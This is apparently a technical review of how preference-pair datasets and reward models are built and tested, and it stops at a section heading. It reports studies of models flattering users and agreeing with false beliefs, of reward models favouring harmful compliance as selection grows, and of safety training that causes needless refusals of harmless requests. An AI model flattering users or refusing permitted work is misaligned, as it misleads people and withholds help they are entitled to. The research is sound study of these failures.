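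| Model | Looping pages after fine-tuning | Looping pages after DPO | Transcription score before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928, 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904, 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819, 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640, 0.654 |

The headline 87.6% reduction for Nanonets is a drop from eight pages to one. Counts this small are weak evidence about any single model except Gemma, but the counts fell for all five. Four of them kept or nearly kept their transcription quality.

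Fine-tuning sometimes made looping more common. The smaller Qwen model, for example, looped on 3 pages before training and on 16 after fine-tuning. Cardoso and colleagues argue that fine-tuning only raises the probability of good text, whereas DPO also directly lowers the probability of loops. This is plausible, and loops are a favourable case for DPO because the models produce them themselves and they look nothing like a correct transcription. But every DPO run in the main experiments included looping rejected answers, so some of the improvement may come from the ordinary pairs in the mixture.

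### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. Generic preference data can encourage it. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also finds preferred answers somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

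*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* gives reason to doubt that deleting a few flattering pairs would fix sycophancy. Training on random subsets of a large delta-learning dataset produced more sycophancy as the subsets grew, and the full effect required at least 75,000 pairs. A developer could therefore discard more than 70% of the data and still get an equally sycophantic model. When a failure comes from a weak tendency spread over so many pairs, adding pairs that oppose it looks more promising than filtering.

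In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) tried this with 1,000 pairs built from trivia questions. DPO reduced the rate at which Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed with users' false beliefs from 28% to 2%, and the rate for Gemma-2-2B from 52% to 28%. These effects are far larger than those in SeaPO or RISE, partly because Pandey measured the failure itself rather than general ability.

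He also trained each model on neutral pairs as a control, but these are not generic quality comparisons. The closest thing to a generic comparison in his work is Zephyr-7B, a chat model that other developers made from Mistral-7B with supervised fine-tuning and generic DPO. Zephyr-7B was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B. The supervised fine-tuning may have caused some of the increase, so this is only weak evidence that generic pairs can increase sycophancy.

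Pandey also found that a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, signals that a statement is false, both when the model is judging the statement and when it is responding to a user who believes it. He built a detector for this signal from the sycophancy prompts and applied it to lying. It worked almost equally well before and after DPO, so the training seems to have changed how the models use the signal without changing the signal itself. Pandey suggests that sycophancy could return under prompts that restore the old behaviour. His tests used single exchanges, so they wouldn't show whether it returns when a user keeps insisting.

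Selecting pairs by one label doesn't guarantee the intended result either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a DPO baseline built from Qwen3-8B's own answers. A judge marked whether each of ten answers per prompt endorsed what the user had done. Each pair combined a chosen answer whose mark matched that of a human reply with a rejected answer whose mark didn't. The model learned to rank these pairs, but on one of two datasets it still missed the target rate of endorsement, perhaps because it had ranked them by some other difference.

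### Effects on other failures

Training against one failure can reduce other failures, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Xu and colleagues tested their mathematics models on logic puzzles and programming, which the training data didn't include. The logic score is the share of grid-puzzle cells that a model filled in correctly, and MBPP is a second programming test.

| Model and training | Logic cells | MBPP | HumanEval |
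|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, before | 21.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, generic DPO | 20.8 | 42.0 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, RISE | 23.2 | 42.4 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 13.5 | 52.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, generic DPO | 8.8 | 52.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RISE | 12.0 | 53.2 | 67.6 |

RISE beat generic DPO in all six comparisons, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so RISE's 2.4-point lead there amounts to four more correct programs. Llama also solved fewer logic cells after RISE than before any training. These results suggest that the edited pairs harmed performance outside mathematics less than generic pairs did, and may have improved it somewhat. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the main benefit of a controlled difference was less unintended change.

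Results from Rao and colleagues also suggest that the effects are broad and only weakly linked to the type of error rejected. Rejecting hallucinations raised the GSM8K score more than rejecting logic or correctness errors did, even though arithmetic depends on logic and correctness. Rejecting logic errors raised the TruthfulQA score by 17.1 points, almost as much as the 18.4 points from rejecting hallucinations. The models may have learned a general preference for sound answers over damaged ones, with the type of damage making only a small difference.

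The harmful side effects appear where a failure has an opposite. The opposite of sycophancy is stubbornness, and pairs that always favour standing firm could teach a model either to resist unjustified pressure or never to change its mind. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy can make a model worse at accepting good reasons. Its experiments use pairs against caving in (336 for Llama-3.1), pairs that favour changing an answer for a good reason (875), and both sets together. They also include a control missing from SeaPO and Pandey's experiment, which is fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone with the same settings as DPO.

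Pairs that only penalize answering dangerous requests can also teach a model to refuse harmless ones. SaFeR-ToolKit's training raised both safety and helpfulness, so this trade-off isn't inevitable. A developer who targets harmful answers should still add pairs in which the rejected answer refuses a reasonable request, and count both harmful answers and needless refusals after training.

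## Using named failures to train and test reward models

A reward model scores answers rather than writing them, so likelihood displacement can't affect it. Only the difference between two scores matters, so both can fall without harm. Developers can therefore train a reward model on pairs that differ by a single word without the special losses that DPO may need.

When a developer later trains a language model against the reward model, the language model risks learning to give answers that score highly for a bad reason. Suppose a reward model gives every answer containing a list an extra half point. This would barely change the results of a ranking test, because half a point only reverses the order of answers whose scores were already close. But in the ideal solution from the first section, an answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, half a point multiplies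 the odds of a list by $e^5$, or about 148. A language model that used lists in 30% of its answers would end up using them in 98%.

Preference data contain many such shortcuts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets. Although this preference was mild, reward models trained on those datasets learned a strong link between length and score.

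### Pairs against five named biases

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To isolate each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so that both answers in each pair carried traces of rewriting. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair.

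The four reward models in the study were all trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a widely used collection of preference pairs. On average, their preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the study's pairs, and on jargon and vagueness they differed more than half the time. In a sample of the training data, people had picked the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer used it, so the reward models seem to have amplified a slight preference for jargon.

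To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The table illustrates each feature with the egg prompt and gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the reward models disagreed with people.

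| Feature | Exaggerated answer | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Boiling time matters, and several factors affect the yolk. | −22.8 |
| Jargon | Maintain immersion at 100 °C for ten minutes to complete yolk protein coagulation. | −17.1 |
| Length | If you would like a firm yolk, as many people do, then you will want to boil the egg for a total of about ten minutes. | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | What a brilliant question! You're so right to want a firm yolk. Boil it for about ten minutes. | +3.8 |
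| Structure | 1) Boil for ten minutes. 2) Cool in cold water. | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The three smaller changes in the table are weak evidence, because a rate measured on 100 pairs has a sampling error of up to five points. Still, the extra training plausibly increased disagreement on two features, lists and flattery. Before it, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. Training on pairs that always put the feature in the rejected answer would then have made the models prefer both too rarely. Developers should therefore measure a reward model's bias before training against it.

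The answers in these pairs also differ in more than the added flaw, because the rejected answer was already the worse one before GPT-4o edited it. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points higher before the edit and gives 1 extra point for jargon. After the edit adds jargon to the rejected answer, the chosen answer still leads by 2 points, and the pair has a gradient weight of only 0.12. If an answer were instead paired with its own jargon-filled version, the reward model would wrongly score the jargon-filled version 1 point higher, and the weight would be 0.73. That would correct the bias more directly, although Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test it.

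### Crome: naming the qualities that should count

A developer can only write pairs against a bias they know about. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose Crome, a method that doesn't need a list of biases. It identifies the qualities that make an answer good, trains the reward model to respond to changes in each, and uses pairs labeled as ties to discourage the model from rewarding anything else.

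The process starts with an ordinary preference pair from UltraFeedback. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the prompt and both answers, then lists five qualities that matter for that prompt and specific things that would raise or lower each one. In one published example, the prompt asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, and gave accuracy the most weight.

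Gemini then rewrites the chosen answer five times, each time making one quality worse, and the rejected answer five times, each time making one quality better. Each rewrite forms a pair with the answer it came from. A language model, prompted separately, checks whether the rewrite changed the intended quality substantially and left the others alone.

The last kind of pair puts two answers under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. Srivastava and colleagues don't print a tie for the global warming example, so the last row of this table shows one made with the egg prompt.

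| Kind of pair | Prompt | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Table of two causes of global warming | The chosen table, which explains that greenhouse gases trap heat | The same table, but the gases now "make the sky brighter" | First is better |
| Upgraded | Table of two causes of global warming | The rejected table with an added explanation that the gases trap heat | The rejected table, which names the gases but not how they cause warming | First is better |
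| Tie | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | The chosen table | The rejected table | Tie |

Ties are useful because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. The explanation added in the upgraded pair makes the answer longer as well as more accurate, so the reward model could learn to favour length. If the same two answers also appear under the egg prompt, they tie despite their different lengths, because neither table has any information about eggs.

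Degraded and upgraded pairs use the ordinary reward-model loss. For a tie, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.127 when they are two points apart in either direction.

Srivastava and colleagues first train a reward model on the original data alone, then use it to discard pairs that would add little to training. They keep a degraded or upgraded pair only if this model gives the right answer less than an 80% chance of winning, and a tie only if it puts the chance below 30% or above 70%. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

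The published example shows that a rewrite can change more than the intended quality and still pass the checker. The rejected table ended with "See Table 1 for additional information", but there was no Table 1. The rewrite meant to improve only accuracy also removed this line. The rewrite meant to reduce only clarity deleted the explanation of how the gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. The checker passed both, though it rejected a "more concise" version that had lost the table's header.

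A reward model could satisfy every tie by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score, and still reward lists in relevant answers, where the bias matters. Only tests on relevant answers can show whether this happens.

### What Crome improved

Srivastava and colleagues trained the usual type of reward model, which scores each answer separately, and a type that reads two answers together and picks the better one. They compared Crome with training on the original pairs and with RRM, an earlier method that enlarges the dataset to a similar size using answers from other prompts. The table gives accuracy for the models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaged over three training runs. reWordBench is a version of RewardBench with changes that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or added spaces around punctuation.

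| Test and type of reward model | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, separate scores | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench, two answers together | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| reWordBench, separate scores | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| reWordBench, two answers together | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs, separate scores | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |

Crome gave the best results on both RewardBench and reWordBench, but its accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset fell slightly. A developer who checked only the held-out pairs would have concluded that the method did not help. Those pairs contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model that relies on those shortcuts can still score well.

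Crome's largest reported gain on RewardBench, 5.4 points, comes from the model that reads two answers together. When the model scores each answer separately, Crome leads RRM by 2.0 points. All of that lead comes from safety prompts, where Crome is 10.9 points ahead; on the other three categories it averages about one point behind. The reWordBench results are better evidence that Crome reduces the influence of surface features, though Srivastava and colleagues had to rebuild that test from its description because its data weren't public.

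Every version trained with ties was more robust than one trained only on degraded and upgraded answers. Ties under unrelated prompts gave the best RewardBench score. The best reWordBench score came from ties in which a language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. The quality of the rewriting model also made a difference. When the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini, the reward model that reads two answers together led RRM on RewardBench by 2.6 points instead of 5.3.

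None of these versions used a prompt that asked for a worse answer without naming a quality. As a control, such a prompt produced most of the gain in SeaPO and nearly all of it in RISE, so Crome's results can't show how much naming the qualities contributed.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of $N$ answers sampled from Gemma-2-9B-IT. With GPT-4 as the judge, the answers picked by Crome beat those picked by the reward model trained on the original pairs in 28% of comparisons at $N = 4$ and lost in 14%. At $N = 32$ they won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner in both cases, so its win rate rose because there were fewer ties.

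A test with harmful prompts shows how selection exploits a flawed reward model. The table gives the percentage of these prompts on which the selected answer was harmful.

| Answers per prompt | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

Harmful compliance rose with all three reward models as they had more answers to choose from, which suggests that each rewards it to some degree. The rise was slower with Crome. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed at about 6% for all three at $N = 32$. Srivastava and colleagues didn't use any of these reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which would exploit such flaws more than picking one answer out of 32.

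### Tests built from specified errors

Named failures are also useful for testing because they can show what a reward model overlooks. *RM-Bench* (2024) separates substance from style. For each prompt, it starts with a correct and an incorrect answer, both detailed and formatted with headings or lists. A language model then rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted, the other short. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine pairs per prompt.

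| Group | Style of the two answers | Accuracy if the model looks only at style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct answer is longer or more formatted | 100% |
| Normal | Both have the same style | 50% |
| Hard | The incorrect answer is longer or more formatted | 0% |

A reward model that ignored style would do equally well in all three groups, so the gap between Easy and Hard measures how much a model relies on style. The original study tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even leading ones struggled to do better than chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

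*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder format. In most of the test, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. The test has 1,865 prompts in six categories, several of which use the construction methods described earlier for training pairs. For factuality, some answers come from models told to make subtle factual errors, and two language models, judging independently, must agree on whether each answer is accurate. For precise instruction following, each prompt has a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program confirms that three answers break it. For focus, a language model slightly alters the prompt and the incorrect answers respond to the altered version, much as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*.

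Another category tests for the behavior that Crome's ties are meant to teach. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. The reward model should score each of them above every incorrect answer, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than any gap among the correct ones. Otherwise a language model trained with it might learn to always give the same answer, such as "green".

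The highest score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1%, by Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 98.4% on focus, 84.6% on factuality and only 66.3% on precise instructions, where most other leading reward models scored below 50%. A reward model of this quality therefore has little left to learn from answers to altered prompts, but it can still learn from answers that break constraints. When a program can check a constraint, a developer could also use the program's result instead of a reward model's score.

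### Curating existing pairs instead

Skywork-Reward-V2 achieved its scores by cleaning data on a very large scale, so it may not be necessary to write rejected answers at all. Cleaning mainly addresses label noise, meaning pairs whose chosen and rejected answers are swapped. If 20% of the labels on one kind of pair are swapped, the reward-model loss is lowest when the better answer scores $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points higher than the worse one. With 3% swapped, the best lead is 3.48 points. Random noise therefore shrinks the better answer's lead without reversing it. Systematic noise is worse. If annotators mislabel pairs because long answers impress them, the reward model learns to favour length.

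Error injection should produce little label noise, because the rejected answer is a damaged copy of the chosen one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; a different team from LLM-jp's) instead collected 40 million existing pairs and tried to find the good ones. People first verified a small set, using search engines to check facts and running any code. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. In each of eight rounds, the team looked for new pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong. An automatic stage then compared the remaining labels with judgements from reward models and language models. The team kept 26 million pairs.

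In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding curated pairs steadily improved it. Adding back discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped helped further, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

Human curation raised the average test score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by only 0.1. The gain from human curation depended on what the curators had to work with.

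| Human curation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| They also see the qualities to look for and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| They also use search engines and other tools under the full protocol | 74.2 |

The first gain may be due to chance, because each row used a different subset of the data, and training on the three subsets beforehand gave results up to 0.6 points apart. The pattern still fits the earlier argument that naming a failure helps people find it.

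The next table compares the RM-Bench results that Liu and colleagues reported for reward models from several teams. OffsetBias is the closest to a targeted approach because it was trained on data designed to counter named biases.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
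| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

An experimental version of the last model, also trained on the swapped pairs, scored 93.5% on Hard. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet still described the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias.

Curation on this scale can clearly remove most of the style bias that RM-Bench measures. These results don't show that curation beats targeted construction, because the models also differ in base model and amount of data. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the table learned from the same 26 million pairs, yet they score 16 points apart on Hard. No experiment here compares the two approaches on the same budget. The approaches also overlap. The human verification began with Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, which includes OffsetBias data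 according to Bharadwaj and colleagues, and searching for pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes is a form of targeting.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed how much each existing pair counts, which avoids the need to make new pairs. They trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the older Skywork data and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the loss on each part of RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should improve the Hard result but worsen the Easy one, and retrained the model from the start.

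| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| New weights, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| New weights, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, one for each group of pairs, the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17. The Normal score didn't improve, so the reward model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. Using fifteen targets, which treat each subject area separately, gave a better average on RM-Bench but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more. RewardBench 2 is the fairer check because the weights were calculated from RM-Bench.

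One advantage of the weights is that developers can inspect them. The three-target version did much worse on prompts that sound unsafe but deserve an answer, and Wang and colleagues traced most of this to a small class of training pairs. The weights also worked without recalculation on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a Llama model, which suggests that they reflect something about the data and not just one model's quirks.

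### From test score to trained model

A better test score for a reward model is useful only if it leads to a better language model, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *RM-Bench* claims a strong correlation between its scores and the performance of trained language models. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

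Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers by Tülu-3-8B-SFT to each question in seven tests. The average result across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. The benchmark's factuality category was the best predictor, and its mathematics category predicted results in mathematics and coding well.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar data scored 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the original model to about the DPO level. Scores below that range did predict poor results.

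Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the language model, or learned from different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. This compatibility mattered more than the reward model's score, and some of the highest-scoring reward models gave almost no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top reward model to their own base model and prompts, instead of using the finished reward model.

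*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a weaker link for reward models meant to adapt to individual users. The rank correlation between reward models' scores on its test and their results in use was 0.26 for picking the best of several answers and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older tests had lower correlations. All the rank correlations in the paper are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it ranked six reward models. If so, correlations this low are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

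Ranking accuracy is likely to be an imperfect guide to training results. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. If two reward models rank every pair identically, but one separates good from bad answers by two points and the other by a tenth of a point, the second gives a much weaker training signal. Accuracy tests also use a fixed set of answers, while the language model's answers keep changing during reinforcement learning and drift towards whatever the reward model overvalues.

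A developer can check whether a reward model favours a named failure before any reinforcement learning, as the harmful-prompt test did. The developer samples many answers to each prompt, uses the reward model to pick the best answer from sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and counts how often the picked answers show the failure. If invented sources, for example, become more common as the sets get larger, the reward model favours answers that contain them, and training against it would probably make the problem worse.

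## How the data can teach the wrong lesson, and how to check

Checking pairs one at a time can miss a pattern that only shows across the whole dataset. Suppose an editing model adds citations of invented cookbooks to thousands of correct answers, and most of the titles start with "The Complete Guide to". Every pair passes its check, because each rejected answer cites a book that doesn't exist and is otherwise unchanged. But a model trained on these pairs can lower its loss just by avoiding titles that start that way. It might then stop citing real books with such titles and go on inventing books with other titles.

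### Traces of the model that wrote the answers

Traces are usually stronger when different models write the two answers from scratch, because style then differs throughout. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects safety training. They trained each of six open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, changing only the source of the answers. They gave each trained model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the response got a 5. The averages below are calculated from their results for the six models.

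| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer in the original dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
| Preferred answer in the original dataset | Rejected answer in the original dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
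| Best from a pool of eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

Two rows use the same chosen answers, the ones people preferred in the original dataset. Replacing only the rejected answers with the model's own answers raised the attack success rate from 26% to 57%, so poor chosen answers can't explain the increase. Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognise where an answer came from. When GPT-4o wrote all the chosen answers, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, as it would if a model had found an easy way to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

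There is another possible explanation. In the three worst rows, nobody checked that the rejected answer, which the model itself wrote, was worse than the chosen one. Some of those rejected answers may have been good refusals, in which case training would have made refusals less likely.

The damage didn't show on general tests. Across five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, each model's average score was almost the same whichever data source it was trained on. A developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to prefer one dataset to another.

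These results are consistent with those of Curci and colleagues, who found that pairs from many models beat pairs from two. When one model writes the chosen answers and another writes the rejected ones, knowing which model wrote an answer is enough to tell its label. Knowing this helps less when each side mixes answers from many models, and not at all when a single model writes both sides, the arrangement that did best here.

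### How a trace takes over during training

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this process step by step in a different task, document search. Many search systems use a model that places a query close to the documents that answer it and far from those that don't. Developers train it partly on "hard negatives", documents that look relevant but fail to answer the query. The researchers gave the model 15 negatives per query from a real document collection and added three written by a language model. The added negatives raised the score on one of four benchmarks by 0.5 points and lowered the others by 0.5, 2.8 and 3.6 points.

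At the start of training, a written negative influenced the model about as much as a collected one. By the end, the written negative's weight in the loss had fallen to less than a thousandth of its starting value, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model distinguishing written text by its style. They also argue that the written negatives kept moving training in a wrong direction, but this is harder to accept because a negative's influence in their loss is proportional to its weight.

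Something similar can happen in DPO. If a trace alone produces a margin of 3, the pair's gradient weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the pair has little further effect even if the model hasn't learned anything about the named failure.

Their remedy resembles a targeted pair. A language model lists the requirements that a relevant document meets, then writes a document that violates exactly one of them, imitating the style of documents from the collection. An added loss term spreads out the similarity scores of these written negatives, so that a document's score doesn't indicate its source. Both changes helped on TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions.

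| Negatives used in training | Score on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Collected only | 56.75 |
| Collected, plus ordinary written ones | 53.16 |
| Collected, plus ordinary written ones and the extra loss term | 57.11 |
| Collected, plus written ones that violate one requirement | 57.61 |
| Collected, plus one-violation negatives and the extra loss term | 59.02 |

However, when the language model wrote all the negatives, training on negatives with one precise violation each gave scores close to zero on two of the four benchmarks. The relevant documents all came from the real collection, so the trained model could probably separate them from the negatives by source alone. A preference dataset has the same structure if people write the chosen answers and a language model writes all the rejected ones, though the effect should be weaker if the rejected answers are close edits.

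### Checking for traces with a small classifier

Before training the language model, a developer can check whether the chosen and rejected answers differ in ways unrelated to the named failure. To do this, the developer trains a classifier only on unrelated features, such as length, headings, opening words and the name of the model that wrote the answer. If the classifier can pick out the chosen answers on new prompts, the language model could learn to do the same.

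Curci and colleagues ran such a check on pairs written by two fixed models. The larger Qwen3 model wrote the longer answer in 82% of pairs, so length alone predicted the label well. Length was almost useless for a pair of OLMo 2 models. But a simple classifier using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, separated the answers of an OLMo 2 pair on school arithmetic problems with an AUROC of 83%. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a random chosen answer a higher score than a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. For another pair of models, the AUROC was 100%. Curci and colleagues kept both answers to a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing the prompt.

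One classifier for the whole dataset can miss a trace that changes direction between subjects. Suppose the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of its maths answers and 30% of its cooking answers, while the other model uses them in 30% and 80%. With equal numbers of prompts in each subject, both models use bullet points 55% of the time, so the feature seems uninformative. But within each subject, bullet points are enough to identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. A language model can distinguish maths from cooking and learn the pattern in each, so the developer needs to run the check separately for each kind of prompt and each named failure.

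Finding nothing on a short list of features doesn't rule out a trace. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues tried three separate changes to one of their worst datasets. They equalised the average lengths, removed stray formatting, or matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. One model's attack success rate was 51% before the changes, and 49%, 60% and 53% respectively after them. With 100 test requests, each figure has a sampling error of about five points, so none of the changes clearly helped or hurt.

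A broader search can find cues that nobody would think to list. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for surface patterns that predict a label. In one set of mathematics answers, those containing the phrase "let me help you solve" had 22.7 times the odds of being the chosen answer. In another set, which its makers had designed to be neutral on length, differences in word count still predicted which answers were rejected.

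A second classifier, trained on the full text, provides a useful comparison. Wang and colleagues found that attack success was lowest when a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers moderately well. They suggest that near-perfect separation points to a superficial cue, while very poor separation means the labels carry too little information. Their datasets also differed in other ways, so this result does not justify a fixed threshold. For edited pairs, a better comparison is to have the same editor rewrite some answers without adding any error. If a classifier can tell these rewrites from the originals, the editor leaves a trace even when it adds no error.

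Developers can fix this by putting both answers through the same steps, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they rewrote both answers in their reward-model tests. After training, they can test the model on pairs where the suspected cue favours the worse answer. *Style over Substance* (2026) uses such a set to audit judgements of how well texts describe emotions. It collects the pairs where people preferred the answer from the model that usually loses, so a judge that relies only on the models' usual ranking gets them all wrong.

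Some cues are part of the failure, such as the number of sentences in the targeted egg pair, so removing that cue would also remove the lesson. But if it stays, the model may learn to avoid two-sentence answers whatever the prompt says.

### Rejection that spreads too far

In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (BPS), Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this danger by using some failed answers twice. An answer that breaks the instruction in one prompt can follow the instruction in another, so they write that second prompt and swap the labels. The egg example would then look like this:

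| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? Answer in one sentence. | Boil it for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Boil it for about ten minutes. Then cool it in cold water. |
| How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? Answer in two short sentences. | Boil it for about ten minutes. Then cool it in cold water. | Boil it for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. |

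The second row matters because of what a model can get away with on the first row alone. Let $m$ be the margin by which it favours the one-sentence answer, and suppose it ignores the instruction, so that $m$ is the same for both prompts. The loss on the ordinary pair keeps falling as $m$ grows. With both pairs, the total loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$, where neither pair has taught the model anything. To do better, the model has to use the instruction.

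Wang and colleagues started with 2,000 prompts whose constraints a program can check. The model they planned to train, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, answered each prompt three times. Of the 6,000 answers, 3,420 met some constraints but not all, and 2,428 of those met at least half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote hints about what had gone wrong, and the Qwen model used them to correct its answers. The corrections that met every constraint produced 1,443 ordinary pairs.

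For failed answers that were otherwise sound, Gemini then wrote a new prompt describing what the answer did achieve. Merely deleting the broken constraint would have left the two answers equally good. A separate check accepted a reversed pair only if the failed answer was now clearly better and the new prompt didn't give away that answer's text. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

Most reversed pairs concern format or required words, but a few concern content. In one, the original prompt asks which country has the world's largest clock, but the model names the world's largest country. The new prompt asks for the largest country, which makes that answer correct.

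### What the reversed pairs changed

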